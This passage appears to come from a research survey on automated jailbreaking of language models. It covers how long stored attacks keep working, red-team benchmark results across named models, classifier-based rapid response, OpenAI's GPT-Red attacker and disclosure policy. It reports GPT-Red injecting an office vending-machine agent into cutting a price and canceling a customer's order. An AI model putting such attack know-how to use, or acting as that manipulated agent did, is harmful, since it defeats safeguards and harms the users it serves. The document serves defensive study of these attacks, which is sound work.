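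Davies calls time a rough measure, and it reflects one team's skill. Still, the team had jailbroken every model it had tried. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The article also describes a test in which a custom program sent thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system until the system gave a dangerous answer. Automated search can therefore work against at least some deployed systems, though the institute has more expertise than most attackers.

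### How long stored attacks keep working

A strategy library is worth keeping only if its attacks still work after the target's next update. In May 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, found that a public jailbreak made for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The newer model blocked every direct request in the test, which covered weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but the jailbreak succeeded on 100% of the requests. Using it took about 15 minutes.

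Struppek and colleagues ran the test through DeepSeek's official API, where the company could have added a filter against a known prompt. The model's weights are also public, and DeepSeek can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, so a prompt that works on those copies will keep working.

This prompt shows that a stored attack can keep working after a new model is released, but one example isn't enough to tell how long stored attacks usually last. The jailbreaks left DeepSeek-V4-Pro with nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, unlike the two that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude Opus 4.

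A larger comparison from Scale, a company that sells AI testing, shows how much targets differ. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested six models in September 2026. The 1,849 human-written prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 ways of getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt was a single message, and a language model judged whether the reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which had open weights, gave replies that met both criteria for 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

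Scale's 44% and FAR.AI's 100% could both be true of the same model because they measure different things. Scale's figure is the share of prompts that worked, averaged over many tactics of varying quality, while FAR.AI applied a single effective jailbreak to every request. An attacker who can identify the best tactic would succeed much more often than Scale's average.

It would also be a mistake to credit the difference to closed weights alone. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found an enormous gap among closed models. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 fixed attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as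 biology or cybersecurity:

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower bound on the cost to an attacker who uses the same method, and the real cost could be far higher.

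The expert's choices worked 77% of the time on Grok, compared with 6.3% for random ones, and 46% of the time on Gemini, compared with 1.8%. This fits the MemoAttack experiment in which random selection from memory lost most of the benefit. The expert favored techniques with a good track record, which is the knowledge that a managed memory is supposed to collect. That knowledge didn't help on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, where no technique in the collection worked.

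Timm and colleagues excluded every method that revises its prompts in response to the target, including searches like PAIR and TAP. The zeros in the table therefore apply only to stored attacks and don't mean that a model is secure. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

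Updates can also change a model's weaknesses unevenly across topics. The expert-chosen set included ten attacks that were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none of the 500 attacks was universal for biology on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number of universal attacks stayed about the same or rose. A memory that keeps one record per strategy across all topics would average these changes and adjust slowly to the loss in biology.

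### How fast defenders can respond

A developer can shorten the time an attack keeps working by training a defense on the first few examples of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six attack methods, including PAIR and ReNeLLM, on AdvBench requests. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 imitations of one successful prompt from each method, then retrained an input classifier on the imitations. The attacks' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts from the same methods and by a factor of more than 15 on modified versions of those methods.

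A filter that looked for text patterns also blocked most new prompts from the original methods, but it did much worse on the modified versions. This suggests the exact wording of a stored prompt goes out of date sooner than the idea behind it. However, Peng and colleagues prepared the modifications in advance, so nobody searched for weaknesses in the updated classifier. They also assumed that the developer could recognize successful attacks afterwards.

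Anthropic tried the same approach on about 16,000 prompts from human testers. It trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, and the success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. The update also raised the share of harmless questions wrongly flagged in one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

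Anthropic expected that effective public jailbreaks of this kind would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This was a forecast, and it depends on how often new jailbreaks appear as well as how fast the company fixes them. If one appears every $G$ days and stays usable for $L$ days, without overlaps, the share of days with a working jailbreak is

$$\frac{L}{G}.$$

If each jailbreak takes three days to fix and new ones appear no more often than every 15 to 30 days, a system is vulnerable at most 10% to 20% of the time. An automated search that found a new jailbreak every week would raise that share to 43%, even if each fix were just as fast.

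Filters also go out of date. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data and left it unchanged, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. To catch unfamiliar attacks, they built a second detector that separates a suspected jailbreak from its request, combines the jailbreak with several known harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. The second detector was less accurate than a regularly retrained one, but it caught some new attacks that the retrained one missed. It is aimed at the reusable prompts that programs like GPTFuzzer collect.

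### Using the same programs for defense

Anthropic has used successful attacks from its bug bounty as a regression test for its classifiers. The older classifiers blocked 93.1% of these attacks and the new ones blocked 98.3%. MLCommons also reuses existing attacks. It measures a system's safety with and without public jailbreaks and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap".

Because replies are partly random, a regression test should run each stored prompt several times. A prompt that works 46% of the time, the average for successful Best-of-N prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, will fail on a single run more than half the time even if the developer has changed nothing, but it will fail five runs in a row only about 5% of the time. Developers also need to keep some attacks out of training, since a classifier trained on the test prompts can pass without becoming more robust.

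Attacks that aren't in the test set can be used as training data. Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, had it write new attacks, and trained their classifiers on those attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained alongside the models it attacks. GPT‑Red searches for prompt injections, which are instructions that a third party hides in material such as an email or a web page. The user in a jailbreak is trying to get a forbidden answer, whereas the user in the injections OpenAI describes is usually the victim of an attacker who wants the target model to leak data or do something else the user didn't ask for. GPT‑Red's results therefore don't measure resistance to jailbreaks, but it searches in much the same way, by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again.

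OpenAI trained GPT-Red with reinforcement learning against a varied group of defender models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they couldn't earn it by refusing every request. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. GPT-Red stores its experience in its weights, as TrailBlazer does, so there is no list of strategies to inspect.

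In scenarios that differed from its training, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human testers did so in 13%. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts each side made, so part of the gap could come from GPT-Red making more attempts. GPT-Red also manipulated a live AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting a price to $0.50 and canceling another customer's order.

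OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability or increase in unnecessary refusals. The 0.05% is a rate per attempt, so if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 1,000 attempts at one goal would have a 39% chance of at least one success. One family of attacks, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered, succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and still succeeds up to 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Because GPT-5.6 was trained against GPT-Red, testing with a separately trained attacker would better show how well the improvement carries over to other attackers.

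OpenAI describes a similar cycle for its web browser, Atlas. The company found a new class of prompt injections through automated testing and responded by retraining the model and strengthening the safeguards around it.

### Publishing attack code and stored strategies

Researchers have good reasons to publish their attack code and logs. Others could then quickly determine which configuration of PAIR a paper ran, or which target produced the MemoAttack log.

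A filled strategy library is more dangerous to release than the code that builds it, because an attacker can skip the warm-up and use the library on the first goal. The harm depends on how long the library keeps working. A hosted service can retrain its classifiers within days, but the library remains useful against open-weight models for as long as people run them.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks includes a score for discoverability. A technique gets the highest score if it is public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publication can therefore raise a jailbreak's severity rating without any change in what the jailbreak does.

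Researchers differ in how much they disclose. Piet and colleagues released their code and dataset, reasoning that the jailbreaks were already public, and Peng and colleagues released their benchmark. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their classifiers for security. Timm and colleagues sent full transcripts only to the affected companies, and FAR.AI held some attacks back from its tests. FAR.AI's general policy is to report a vulnerability to the developer if a patch is possible, and to share unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

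Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks privately. Both companies' programs for weapons-related jailbreaks require a confidentiality agreement that can cover a vulnerability even after the company has fixed it. These agreements are a particular problem for search papers, because the same attack often works on several companies' models and an agreement with one may prevent the researcher from warning the others. Anthropic's newer program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 requires no such agreement and lets researchers tell other companies.

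Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify every affected developer at once and allow publication after a limited delay. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in how disclosure works. But software security has used a similar system since 1988, and the proposal would suit automated attacks well.

Researchers could already publish enough for others to check a search result without publishing everything an attacker needs to repeat it. They could release the search code, settings, goal identifiers, scores and trial counts, and give the strategy texts and working prompts only to vetted researchers. Anyone could then recompute a success rate or check whether a few strategies account for most of the successes. Repeating the attack with the original library would still require the restricted files.
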